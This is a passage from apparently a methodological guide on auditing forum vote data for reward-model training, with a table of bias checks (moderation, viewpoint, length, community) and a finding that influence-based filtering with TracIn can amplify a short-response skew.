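| 5. Missing judgments: find out who reviewed the "accepted" or unpicked posts | Nobody reviewed most of them | Label a random sample, or use positive-unlabeled learning |
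| 6. Moderators: have reviewers judge a sample without seeing the decisions | Mistaken removals fall mostly on one group or opinion | Relabel those cases or leave them out |
| 7. Viewpoint: compare replies that differ in opinion but not in rudeness | One side keeps winning | Use bridging if individual votes are available, otherwise balance the pairs |
| 8. Length: count how often the longer reply wins | It wins much more often than it does in careful labels for the same task | Balance the pairs by length |
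| 9. Communities: count the pairs from each one | One forum supplies most of the data | Keep the community's name with each pair and report accuracy separately |

A developer with only a public copy of a forum can't fully carry out the second and third checks, and should record that limitation with the data.

The checks need repeating after every filter, because a filter can introduce a new skew. Driss and colleagues found this with TracIn, an older method that scores training examples by their estimated influence on the trusted set. People had preferred the shorter response in 40% of all pairs, but in 81% of the tenth that TracIn ranked highest. A reward model trained on that tenth did far worse on new questions than one trained on all the votes.
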